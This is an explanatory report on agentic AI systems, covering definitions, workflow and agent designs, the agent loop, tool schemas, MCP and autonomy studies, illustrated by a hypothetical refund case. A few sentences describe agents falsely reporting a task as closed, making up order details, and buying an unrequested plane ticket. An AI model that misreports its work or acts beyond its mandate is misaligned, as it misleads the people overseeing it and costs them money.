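# Agentic AI as an operational layer on generative models: how systems carry out tasks instead of only producing content

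## What separates producing content from carrying out a task

Agentic AI is a loose name for computer systems that use a generative model to carry out tasks. A generative model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces content (text, code, images) in response to an input. An agentic system surrounds the model with software that acts on the output, for example by looking up an order, changing a customer record or sending a payment. Most commercial interest has come since the start of 2023, although computer scientists had been writing programs they called agents for decades. Programming and customer support are the main business uses so far. The field has no settled definition, and part of the disagreement is over how much the surrounding software adds to a model that already writes well.

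### What a generative model does

Most agentic systems are built on a large language model (LLM), a generative model that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. From the input, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the software running it picks one and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. This cycle builds up a piece of text until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer or the output reaches a length limit.

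The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. The instructions, the conversation and any documents all have to fit inside it. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025), a survey of the field, puts early windows at a few thousand tokens and recent ones at millions. The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chat product seems to remember a conversation because its software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Similarly, the model can use a shop's order database only if a program fetches the relevant lines and puts them into the window.

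### An $80 refund

If a customer tells an online shop that an $80 item arrived damaged, an LLM can draft a good reply in seconds, with an apology and a statement that $80 is on its way back to the customer's card. But nobody has issued the refund, so if a clerk sends the email as it stands, the shop misinforms the customer. Settling the complaint takes six steps, and the email is the last.

| Step | What it needs | What it changes outside the model |
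|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the message | The customer's text | Nothing |
| 2. Find the order | A name or order number from step 1 | Nothing |
| 3. Check the refund policy | The item and delivery date from step 2 | Nothing |
| 4. Pay the refund | The amount and card from step 2, the verdict from step 3 | $80 leaves the shop's account |
| 5. Update the ticket | The payment reference from step 4 | The shop's support record |
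| 6. Write to the customer | The outcome of step 4 | A message the shop cannot take back |

The last three steps have side effects, meaning they change something outside the model. If a draft is bad, the system only has to write another, but repeating step 4 may cost another $80.

The middle column also matters because the delivery date and the payment reference appear nowhere in the customer's message. A model that writes up the whole case at once has to make them up, and its account will look as complete as a true one. A system that carries out the steps gets those values from the shop's own records, but errors from those records also carry into later steps. If step 2 returns a different order by the same customer, step 4 refunds the wrong amount, and steps 5 and 6 record and announce it.

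A generated text is finished when the model produces the end token, but the refund is finished only when the payment system shows one payment of $80, the ticket matches it and the customer has been told. An agent can write that the case is closed when none of this is true, so anyone checking the work has to look in the payment system. Some tasks leave no text worth checking. Schneider gives the example of an agent that schedules a company's computing jobs to save money, where the user never sees a product.

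The change with the widest consequences is that a person no longer reads the model's output before it takes effect. Most of a model's mistakes used to go no further than that reader. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If the assistant had only suggested the ticket in a chat, the user could have ignored it and lost nothing.

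How often people still check a model's output before it takes effect can be partly measured. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls made by customers using the company's Claude models. A tool call is structured output that names a function and its arguments, which the surrounding software may then run. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer (step 6 above). Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Claude itself did the classifying, "in some way" may mean much less than reading each step, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering,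 where a bad edit is usually easy to undo. They also don't measure how often a person checks a refund before it goes out.

### What people mean by "agent" and "agentic"

The term "agent" is much older than generative models. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) takes as its starting point, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. In the 1990s, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), better hardware led many to expect an imminent breakthrough in software agents. The programs of that period followed handwritten rules and coped badly with situations the rules didn't cover. AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, replaced the rules with an LLM. The user typed in a goal,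 and the program had OpenAI's GPT-4 split it into subtasks, called outside services such as web search, fed the results back and asked GPT-4 what to do next. AutoGPT became famous within weeks, but it was also notorious for repeating the same subtask endlessly.

In one of several later definitions, Shavit and colleagues call AI systems agentic if they "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". They treat this as a matter of degree, with four components: how hard the goal is, how complex the environment is, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without a person. They see no clear line between an agent and a model like GPT-4. This approach works well for comparing two systems but is less useful for the shop. Its refund task is easy for any clerk, so it would score low on the first component even though it moves money.

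Schneider draws a sharper contrast. His short definition says that generative AI generates and transforms content on specific instructions, while agentic AI pursues goals on its own in changing environments that demand adaptation, interaction and reasoning. His longer version adds planning, reflection and elaborate use of tools. The problem is that this combines reasoning with effects outside the model, and a task can involve much of one and little of the other. A model may reason for an hour over a mathematical proof and change nothing outside itself, while the refund needs hardly any planning but has three side effects.

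Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, base the distinction on the number of agents. They call a single LLM with tools an "AI agent" and reserve "agentic AI" for groups of specialised agents that divide a goal among themselves and coordinate. They contrast a smart thermostat, which manages the heating alone, with a house in which separate agents for weather, energy prices and security share information. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compares existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). A post presenting that report, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, calls the two terms closely related but "not interchangeable", for much the same reason. Inria (2026), the French computing research institute, lists multi-agent collaboration among the features common to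 all the definitions it collected, but OpenAI's definition does not require it.

Many writers use "AI agents" and "agentic AI" interchangeably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 products, does so, as does the French government's advisory council on AI in Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Artificial Intelligence in the Agentic Age* (2026). In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) go further and call it a technical mistake to require multiple agents. They compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks with the documentation of six developers and concluded that one system with tools and a goal already qualifies as agentic. Their standard comes from companies that sell agents and benefit from a broad use of the term, so it can't settle what the term should mean. Their concern about the narrow usage still holds, because a regulator who adopts it may overlook a single agent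 that can already do harm.

From here on, *agentic system* means any system that carries out steps based on a model's output, whether code or the model chooses those steps. An *agent* is an agentic system in which the model chooses the next step based on the results so far. The *operational layer* is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps the task's state, enforces limits and ends the run; developers also call it a "harness" or "scaffold". These definitions include single agents because one agent can send an $80 refund to the wrong card just as five can, and the shop needs the same protection in both cases. Coordinating several agents adds further problems to those of execution. The OECD uses "agentic AI" for what this report calls a system of several agents.

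### Does the distinction hold up?

One objection is that nothing new has happened, because the model still only generates text. When an agent "pays a refund", the model produces tokens that name a payment function and an amount, in the same way that it produces an apology in an email. As Sapkota and colleagues describe it, the model generates a structured request and an orchestration layer executes it.

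This is correct as a claim about the model, but the difference lies in the system. Suppose two copies of the same model produce an identical request for an $80 payment. The first copy's output appears in a chat window, where someone reads it and nothing more happens. Software passes the second copy's output to the payment provider, and the shop pays $80. Inspecting the two models would not reveal which one's output led to the payment. Osmond and Jego argue that a state-of-the-art LLM that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. AutoGPT is a real example, since GPT-4 was already available and Richards added only a program around it.

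That reply needs two qualifications. First, text has always had effects through the people who act on it. A clerk who trusts the draft and pays the refund has turned generated content into a payment, and a clerk who approves forty drafts a minute is barely checking them. The distinction is therefore between output that waits for a person's decision and output that software acts on directly, and it blurs when the person reviews carelessly enough. Second, the write access in Osmond and Jego's example lets a weak model change a database but doesn't make it able to finish a task. AutoGPT had the loop and the tools, and it still kept repeating itself without making progress.

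The second objection, which I find harder to dismiss, is that "a layer on top" describes the models of 2023 better than recent ones. Developers now train models to carry out tasks. Sapkota and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Claude to interpret a computer screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. Schneider counts learnt tool use among the steps from generative to agentic AI, and he notes that users once needed special prompts to get a model to reason step by step, whereas newer models do it unasked. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 itself moves across tools and "keeps going until it's done", in a description reproduced on ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* page. A vendor's description proves little about how well the model does this, but it shows what the vendor set out to build.

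The model's trained parameters now handle much of what AutoGPT had to force from outside, including choosing a suitable tool, noticing that a lookup failed, and recognising that the job is finished. Modern harnesses also take over some work that looks like thinking. Schneider's examples are condensing a long history to fit the context window and letting an agent revise its own instructions.

Even a trained model, however, needs a program to carry out its actions. A model that has learnt to operate a computer outputs a description of a click, and the program performs the click. What the program does can also change while the model stays the same. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users approve each action by default but can switch this off. Anthropic found that newer users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so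 in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic suggests growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as causes, but its data cannot separate their effects.

A better-trained model will pick the right order more often and be more likely to try again when a lookup fails. But the access the shop has given the software around the model determines whether $80 can leave the account without a person's approval.

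## Choosing between a single response, a fixed workflow and an agent

A shop that wants software to handle damaged-item complaints can give the model different amounts of control. The model might only draft the reply, while a clerk does the rest. In a fixed workflow, a program goes through the six steps in order and calls the model only to read the message and write the email. With an agent, the shop gives the model a set of tools and lets it decide what to do next. More control lets the model handle cases nobody planned for, but it also tends to make runs more expensive and less predictable. Most of the companies that researchers have interviewed chose a fixed workflow.

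### Who should choose the steps

A task needs execution only if producing a text doesn't finish it. A single response is enough for a clerk who wants a summary of a long complaint, because the clerk will read the summary before doing anything. Connecting the model to the payment system would add risk and no benefit. The refund needs more than a single response because $80 has to be transferred. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) advises developers to look for the simplest solution and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. For many applications, Schluntz and Zhang write, one call to the model is usually enough if the prompt contains the relevant documents and a few examples.

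When a task does need execution, it matters whether someone can list the steps beforehand. The shop can list them for damaged-item complaints, which all go through roughly the same six steps. An engineer investigating why the checkout page fails for some customers can't, because each finding changes what she should look at next.

An agent becomes useful when the result of one step changes *which* step should come next. A task doesn't need an agent just because later steps use earlier results. Step 4 of the refund uses the amount from step 2, and ordinary code can pass that along. But if the lookup finds no order, the right next step might be to search by email address, ask the customer for the order number, or check whether the purchase came from another shop. A programmer can write out three such branches. If there are thirty, including some nobody has thought of yet, the model may well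 choose better than the code.

The shop also needs a way to tell whether the task has succeeded. An agent chooses its next step based on results, so it needs reliable ones, such as a payment record or a software test that passes or fails. Schluntz and Zhang consider programming a good fit for agents partly because automated tests can verify the code. If the model's own account is the only evidence of success, nothing corrects a run that has gone wrong.

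Whether the shop can undo a mistake matters more for deciding which steps should wait for a person than for deciding who chooses the steps. Within the same task, the model can be free to look up an order but have to wait for a person before paying.

Ordinary scripted automation sits at the end of the same scale where no model is used. Companies were automating office work long before LLMs, often with robotic process automation (RPA), software that repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how trained staff assemble such workflows from ready-made blocks in a graphical editor. An event or a schedule typically starts the workflow, which then runs unattended. Many of these automation platforms now offer blocks that call an LLM to draft a reply, summarise a message or pass it to the right employee.

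The shop needs a model because customers write in their own words and forget the order number. If they reported damage through a web form, with an order number and a reason from a menu, a script could pay every small claim that met the policy without a model. Incomplete, free-form messages are a good reason to use a model for step 1, but they don't by themselves justify letting the model choose the other five steps.

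### Workflows, agents and five patterns

The terms for this choice come from Schluntz and Zhang's guide, which divides agentic systems into *workflows*, where models and tools follow paths fixed in code, and *agents*, where the model directs the process. They also describe a simpler building block, the "augmented LLM", a model with search, tools or memory attached. Willison welcomed that term in *Building effective agents*, a blog post on the guide, because he had seen people call such a model an agent and thought this was wrong.

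Developers still use the distinction, and the usual advice has hardly changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with workflows and moving to agents only when a task requires the model to choose its own steps. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on assigning customs codes to goods, reports that practitioners prefer workflows when the stages are stable and known in advance, because workflows vary less from run to run and make faults easier to trace and costs easier to control. *FlowScout* (2026) notes that agents, by contrast, may use different tools and act in a different order on similar requests, with unpredictable results.

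Schluntz and Zhang describe five patterns for building workflows. In prompt chaining, each call to the model works on the previous call's output, and code can check results between calls. In routing, a call classifies the input and sends it down one of several paths, so that a refund request gets different instructions and tools from a technical question. Parallelisation means running several calls at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same part, in which case code can count the answers as votes. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one model divides a task among other model calls and combines their results. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a draft and another criticises it, and the cycle repeats until the draft is good enough.

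The orchestrator doesn't fit well in this list, because the model chooses the subtasks after seeing the input instead of following ones set in code. By the guide's own definition, that is close to being an agent, so the boundary between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest.

The refund can use most of these patterns without letting the model choose the amount or the card. A routing call classifies the message as a damage complaint. A second call extracts the customer's name, the item and the order number in a fixed format. Code then looks up the order and confirms that it belongs to this customer and that the return period hasn't expired before the workflow continues. If the customer attached a photo, three parallel calls can vote on whether it shows damage. Code then reads the price from the order, pays that amount and updates the ticket. Finally, one call writes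 the email and another checks it against the payment record.

This design breaks down when a customer has bought two of the same item and only one is damaged, paid partly with a gift card, or would prefer a replacement. The code can pass such cases to a clerk, but if they are common, an agent becomes more attractive. Schluntz and Zhang name customer support as one of two especially promising uses for agents. They argue that support conversations are open-ended, that software can issue refunds, and that the company can measure how many cases are resolved. Their argument would also apply to an agent that holds the conversation and searches the records, then hands over to a fixed payment program with its own checks.

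There is little direct evidence that fixing more of a task in advance improves results. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) compares an agent's performance on 12 finance tasks under brief, vague instructions and under instructions that specified which files to use and what the output should look like. With the specific instructions, the agent passed more of the intermediate checkpoints on most tasks, though several tasks showed no change, and neither the number of steps nor the cost rose significantly. Because a model chose the steps in both conditions, the experiment supports telling an agent what you already know about the task, but it doesn't show that fixing the steps in code works better.

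A workflow can cost more to run than an agent. *FlowScout* presents a method that generates workflows automatically from records of past tasks. These workflows were more effective than ReAct, a standard agent loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, but cost at least 24% more to run.

Developers may also have reason to remove fixed steps over time, since some only make up for weaknesses that better models no longer have. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* tells developers to keep asking what their software can stop doing as Claude improves, while still setting boundaries carefully. This suggests that the shop should sort its code by purpose. It can remove a rule that splits a long complaint into short pieces because an older model lost track, but it should keep the rule that a refund can't exceed the price of the order, however good the model gets.

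### What a check is worth

Suppose the shop pays $6 for a clerk to settle a complaint by hand, while an agent run costs $0.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. These figures, like the rest of this example, are hypothetical.

In one arrangement, a clerk checks each case before any money moves, at $1.20 a check, and redoes the failures by hand. In another, nobody checks, and each undetected error costs the shop an average of $60 in unrecoverable money and time spent on complaints. The table also shows two imperfect checks.

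| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk does everything | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Agent, and a clerk who catches every error | $0.50 + $1.20 + 10% × $6 | $2.30 |
| Agent, no check | $0.50 + 10% × $60 | $6.50 |
| Agent, and a clerk who catches half the errors | $0.50 + $1.20 + 5% × $6 + 5% × $60 | $5.00 |
| Agent, and free code checks that catch two-thirds of the errors | $0.50 + 6.7% × $6 + 3.3% × $60 | $2.90 |

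The agent is equally accurate in every row. A careful clerk's check turns each $60 loss into $6 of rework, which saves far more than the $1.20 the check costs. Without any check, the shop would be better off not using the agent.

People who ask for a draft usually read it before using it, which provides this check at no extra cost, so a model that is wrong one time in ten still saves a lot of work. When software acts on the output directly, nobody reads it first, and the shop has to pay for a check or find a much more accurate agent. With the other numbers unchanged, going without a check becomes cheaper than a perfect check only when the agent fails in fewer than about 1 in 45 cases, a success rate of nearly 98%. A model that is accurate enough to draft refunds can therefore still make far too many errors to pay them unsupervised.

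Whether a check is worthwhile depends as much on the size of the loss as on the error rate. At 90% success, skipping the check is cheaper when the average undetected error costs less than $18. A badly worded note on a ticket probably costs less than that, so it makes sense for the shop to have its clerks check payments but not notes.

The $2.30 also depends on the clerk catching every error. If the clerk catches only half, the cost more than doubles, and if the clerk catches less than about a third, the shop would do better to handle every complaint by hand. Code that compares the payment with the order may be more useful than a tired clerk, but only for errors that the shop can describe in a rule. Errors can also come in clusters, which an average doesn't show. A misread policy can produce the same wrong refund hundreds of times before anyone checks.

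### What companies had deployed by 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what companies choose. It draws on data collected between April and November 2025, from interviews with 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and six with pilots, and 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Its main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use.

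Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. One system, which automates insurance claims, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each step but can't change the order. Only one team allowed unrestricted exploration, in an isolated environment where automated tests verified the results. Most of the systems Pan and colleagues call "agents" are thus workflows in Anthropic's sense, some with a small agent inside a step. The teams said they limited autonomy to keep the systems controllable and let human experts oversee them.

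The survey results are consistent with this. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their system could run at most ten steps before it needed input from a user, and 47% said at most four. Prototypes and research systems had looser limits. Respondents reported the maximum as they understood it, so a typical run may be shorter. Needing input also doesn't always mean needing approval, since the system might only need an order number.

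Respondents also commonly used human evaluation (74%), more often than they had a language model judge the output (52%). Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. However, only 31 people answered, and they could select several methods, so the figure shows that human review is widespread but not that it is the main method. It also combines experts who test a system during development with people who approve its actions in daily use. At one software company, for example, the agent recommends a fix and an engineer decides whether to carry it out.

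Six of the interviewed teams allowed their agents only to read data. Systems for outside customers had especially tight restrictions, including fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps. About two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a person to check their work. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative. Of those, 83% preferred the agent, but they were judging systems they had helped build.

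The sample limits how far these findings generalise. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their professional networks and expanded from there. Most of the organisations they reached were in the Americas, with a few in Europe. They advertised the survey on social media and at events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and every question was optional. Even if the 31 people who answered the evaluation question had been a random sample, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

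A bigger problem is that the main analysis in *Measuring Agents in Production* includes only systems that reached production or a pilot. It shows that simple designs were normal among the deployed systems Pan and colleagues could reach in 2025. In a lay summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they write that "the best agents are deliberately simple", but their data can't establish this because they don't compare the failure rates of simple and complex systems.

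### How much autonomy has grown since

Anthropic's 2026 study of agents in use found that Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length, but this applied only to the top 0.1% of turns. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic attributes partly to a wave of new users. The newsletter Latent Space reports that they lengthened again with the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

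The way people supervise the agent changed more clearly. Experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

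Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The company sells those models, and its conclusion rests mainly on programming, where watching and interrupting works well because a developer can usually reverse a bad edit. A clerk who interrupts after a refund has gone out is too late. Even if a model can run alone, supervision can be worthwhile because of the harm its remaining errors could do. Customer service, sales and finance each accounted for no more than a few per cent of the tool calls Anthropic studied, so its data are little guide to how businesses in those fields should balance autonomy and supervision. Programming use has kept growing, and in a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week using the tool.

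Some evidence on the tools developers install covers a wider range of companies. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads to 65%. (The summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* gives 24% instead of 27%.) Over the year to January 2026, the number of MCP servers (the programs that package these tools) that could make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200, many of them for cryptocurrency.

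These numbers show that agents could do more, but not that they do it unsupervised. Agents may never have called the downloaded tools, or may have called them only with approval, and software development made up 90% of the downloads. Atlassian, which sells project-management and support software, counts actual calls and reports that nearly a third of those to its MCP tools write data. That is less than half of Stein's share, although it comes from promotional material and covers one company's products. Cohere (2026) counted 696,291 public tools in May 2026 but searched more directories than Stein did, so the difference between the two totals isn't a growth rate. None of this research repeats Pan and colleagues' question about how many steps a business system may take before a person gets involved.

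At least one large operation has deliberately moved away from agents as it gained experience. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of cloud-network incidents a month. An agent investigates any new kind of incident and needs a person's approval before it changes anything. Once at least ten runs have succeeded and at least 90% of them followed the same sequence of actions, the system can turn that sequence into a workflow that uses the model only to interpret or classify information. After 50 more successes and a human review, the system can handle that kind of incident with plain code alone.

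In eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. Agents still handled about a quarter of runs, and hybrid workflows handled the rest. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled. Malik works for the team that runs the system and had no control group. The approach also depends on the same problems recurring. Refund complaints do recur, so the shop could start with an agent under close supervision and use its records to find out which steps to write as code.

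The code won't stay correct forever. At Microsoft, an update to network equipment changed the format of a command's output, which broke a fully scripted procedure. The system automatically moved the procedure back to the hybrid form, where the model could read the new format. After a series of runs without errors, the system returned the procedure to plain code.

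## How a model's output becomes an action

During a run, the model outputs a tool call, the operational layer determines whether to execute it, and the result goes back to the model. This continues until the model stops outputting tool calls or the layer ends the run.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide to building agents describes them as usually just LLMs that use tools in a loop and respond to the results. In simplified code, the shop's loop looks like this:

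```
history = [instructions, customer's message]

repeat at most 20 times:
    reply = model(history, tool descriptions)
    add reply to history

    if reply contains no tool call:
        deliver reply and end the run

    for each tool call in reply:
        if its form is wrong:         result = what is wrong
        else if the shop forbids it:  result = the reason
        else:                         result = run the tool
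        add result to history

pass the case to a person and end the run
```

The model keeps nothing from one pass to the next, so each time the layer sends it the instructions, the history so far and a description of each tool. The model returns text, a tool call or both. The layer first checks the form of a tool call, for example that it includes an order number and that the amount is a whole number. It then checks whether the shop's rules allow the call. A rule might block any refund above the price of the order, or hold it until a clerk approves it.

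Errors and refusals go into the history like any other result, so the model can try to correct itself on the next pass. A specific message such as "the order number must look like A-12345" helps it do this much more than "error 400".

The run normally ends when the model returns text without a tool call, which the layer treats as the end of the task. Otherwise, the layer stops the run after 20 passes. Anthropic's guide mentions a maximum number of passes as a common way to keep control. A layer can also limit time or spending.

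Because each call resends the history, the number of tokens sent grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens and each pass adds 300. A run with *n* model calls then sends 2,000*n* + 300 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens to the model. A run of seven calls sends 20,300 tokens. A run of 300 calls, about 43 times as many, sends about 14 million tokens, nearly 700 times as many, unless the layer condenses the history along the way.

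### What the model sees of a tool

The model never sees the code that pays the refund. It sees a description, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The shop's might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund one item to the card used for the order. This moves money. Look up the order and check the policy first. To send a new item instead, use create_replacement.",
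  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$"
      },
      "item_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "description": "For $80, write 8000."
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "missing", "wrong_item"]
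      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "item_id", "amount_cents", "reason"]
  }
}
```

The description in words helps the model choose the tool, and the schema below it sets out the arguments. The pattern requires an A, a hyphen and five digits, and the reason must be one of three values. To use the tool, the model writes a call:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A-20417",
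    "item_id": "LAMP-02",
    "amount_cents": 8000,
    "reason": "damaged"
  }
}
```

The layer can automatically check this call against the schema. The check would catch a missing item or a four-digit order number, but it can't show that A-20417 belongs to the customer who complained. The call also contains no card number. The tool takes the card from the order, so the model can't enter a different one.

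Anthropic's guide recommends that tool descriptions include examples, unusual cases, the required format and a clear distinction from similar tools. Schluntz and Zhang report that they spent more time improving their programming agent's tools than its overall instructions.

### The refund from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken and she wants her money back. She gives no order number, but the shop has her email address.

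| Model call | What the model returns | What the layer adds to the history | Effect outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_orders`, with her email address | Order A-20417: one lamp, $80, arrived three days ago | Reads only |
| 2 | `check_policy`, with the order number and "damaged" | Full refund within 30 days of arrival | Reads only |
| 3 | `issue_refund`, with 8000 cents | Payment P-7731, status "pending" | **Starts an $80 payment** |
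| 4 | `get_payment`, with P-7731 | $80, status "paid" | Reads only |
| 5 | `update_ticket`, with P-7731 | Ticket status "refunded" | **Changes the support record** |
| 6 | `send_email`, with the text of the message | Email status "sent" | **Sends a message to the customer** |
| 7 | A short summary and no tool call | Nothing, because the run ends | None |

The complaint is in the message history from the start, so the model can read it without a tool call. The fourth call wasn't one of the task's six steps. The model made it because the refund tool returned "pending", and it was too early to tell the customer about a payment that might still fail. If the first search had found two lamps, the model could have asked her which one was broken.

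### Where the loop came from

This loop became widely known through *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". Earlier methods had a model do one or the other. *ReAct* adds thoughts, written in ordinary language, to the actions an agent can choose, such as running a search. A thought doesn't change the environment, but the model reads it before choosing again. To get a model to work this way, people solved a few example tasks, typed their thoughts above their actions, and put these worked examples in the prompt.

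The ReAct paper credited the method's gains to interleaving thought and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that. In tests that included AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the new task, and even replacing a word with a synonym could disrupt it.

This is a serious problem for ReAct's explanation of why thoughts help, but less of a problem for the loop itself. The model can't know when the lamp arrived until a tool returns the date, no matter how it reasons. The criticism also concerns prompts with worked examples, which matter less now that developers train models to use tools.

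### Four ways to reach other software

The most direct way is function calling, as in the refund example. The shop's programmers write the tools and their descriptions, and the model provider's interface returns each call in a fixed format that code can read. This works well for a few tools inside one program. But if the shop has five agent programs and eight business systems, connecting every program to every system could take 40 separate pieces of code.

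Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with other systems, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). MCP replaces the separate connections with a common format. Each business system gets one server, and each agent program is written to communicate with servers, so 13 pieces of software can replace 40. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the agent program as the host, which can run several clients that handle the connections to servers. A client requests a server's list of tools, and the host gives the tool descriptions to the model. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the call to the server.

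The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change is that the protocol no longer keeps state between requests (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The new version removes the opening handshake between client and server, along with the identifier that tied later requests to the same session. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that has to remember something between calls issues its own identifier, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. The change makes it simpler to run a server on many machines, but the model may have one more value to copy correctly.

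A summary from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project also lists stricter authorisation and a formal framework for optional extensions. In November 2026, the project announced on its blog that it would publish two releases a year, in March and September, with the next planned for 30 March 2027. These changes don't improve the tools themselves, so a refund tool with a misleading description is still misleading when used over MCP.

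A third way is for the model to write code that the layer runs. In late 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only two general tools, a command line and a text editor, to fix 49% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the best result at the time. More recently, Anthropic has recommended that agents also write code to call their other tools. For example, if a faulty batch of lamps produces 200 complaints, a short program can look up all 200 orders and return one list, so the model doesn't have to make 200 separate calls.

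The drawback is that the same program could issue 200 refunds while the layer receives only a single call to run code. Any limit on refunds then has to be inside the refund function or the payment system, where the program can't bypass it.

### Operating a screen

When software has no interface for other programs, an agent can use the screen as a person would. The layer sends the model a screenshot, carries out the click or typing the model returns, and takes a new screenshot.

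*OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators published in June 2026, tests agents on 108 long computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the first OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading a guide, collecting receipts from an email account, matching them with bank charges and finding an employee number in an earlier claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim.

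The lab runs its own copies of 31 websites so that every agent encounters the same pages, and a simulated user can answer questions. The score depends only on the final state of the computer, which is checked against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it earns partial credit for passing some.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the original tests. It completed 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps and had an average partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 a task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 a task. Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the older, shorter benchmark. In the lab's comparison by task length, no model completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

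Agents more often failed because they forgot a constraint, missed information that arrived partway through, or guessed when they should have asked than because they clicked in the wrong place, which was rarely the main problem. Screenshots also cause some errors. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) summarises a talk by Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's developers, who explained that the screen can change while the model is still processing the last screenshot. In another example, two concert seats look adjacent on the seating plan, but the page's code shows that they aren't.

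Newer models score higher, but no published result is clearly comparable with the earlier ones. When Yutori checked the official leaderboard in September for its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), it hadn't changed since 25 June. The closest comparison is Claude Opus 5's 31.43% completion rate on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. According to Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, Snorkel ran Opus 5 with the same settings as the best Opus 4.8 run, including the step limit, maximum reasoning and several actions per step. The tasks and grading changed in August, and neither Snorkel nor Steel.dev specifies which release of the tasks Snorkel used.

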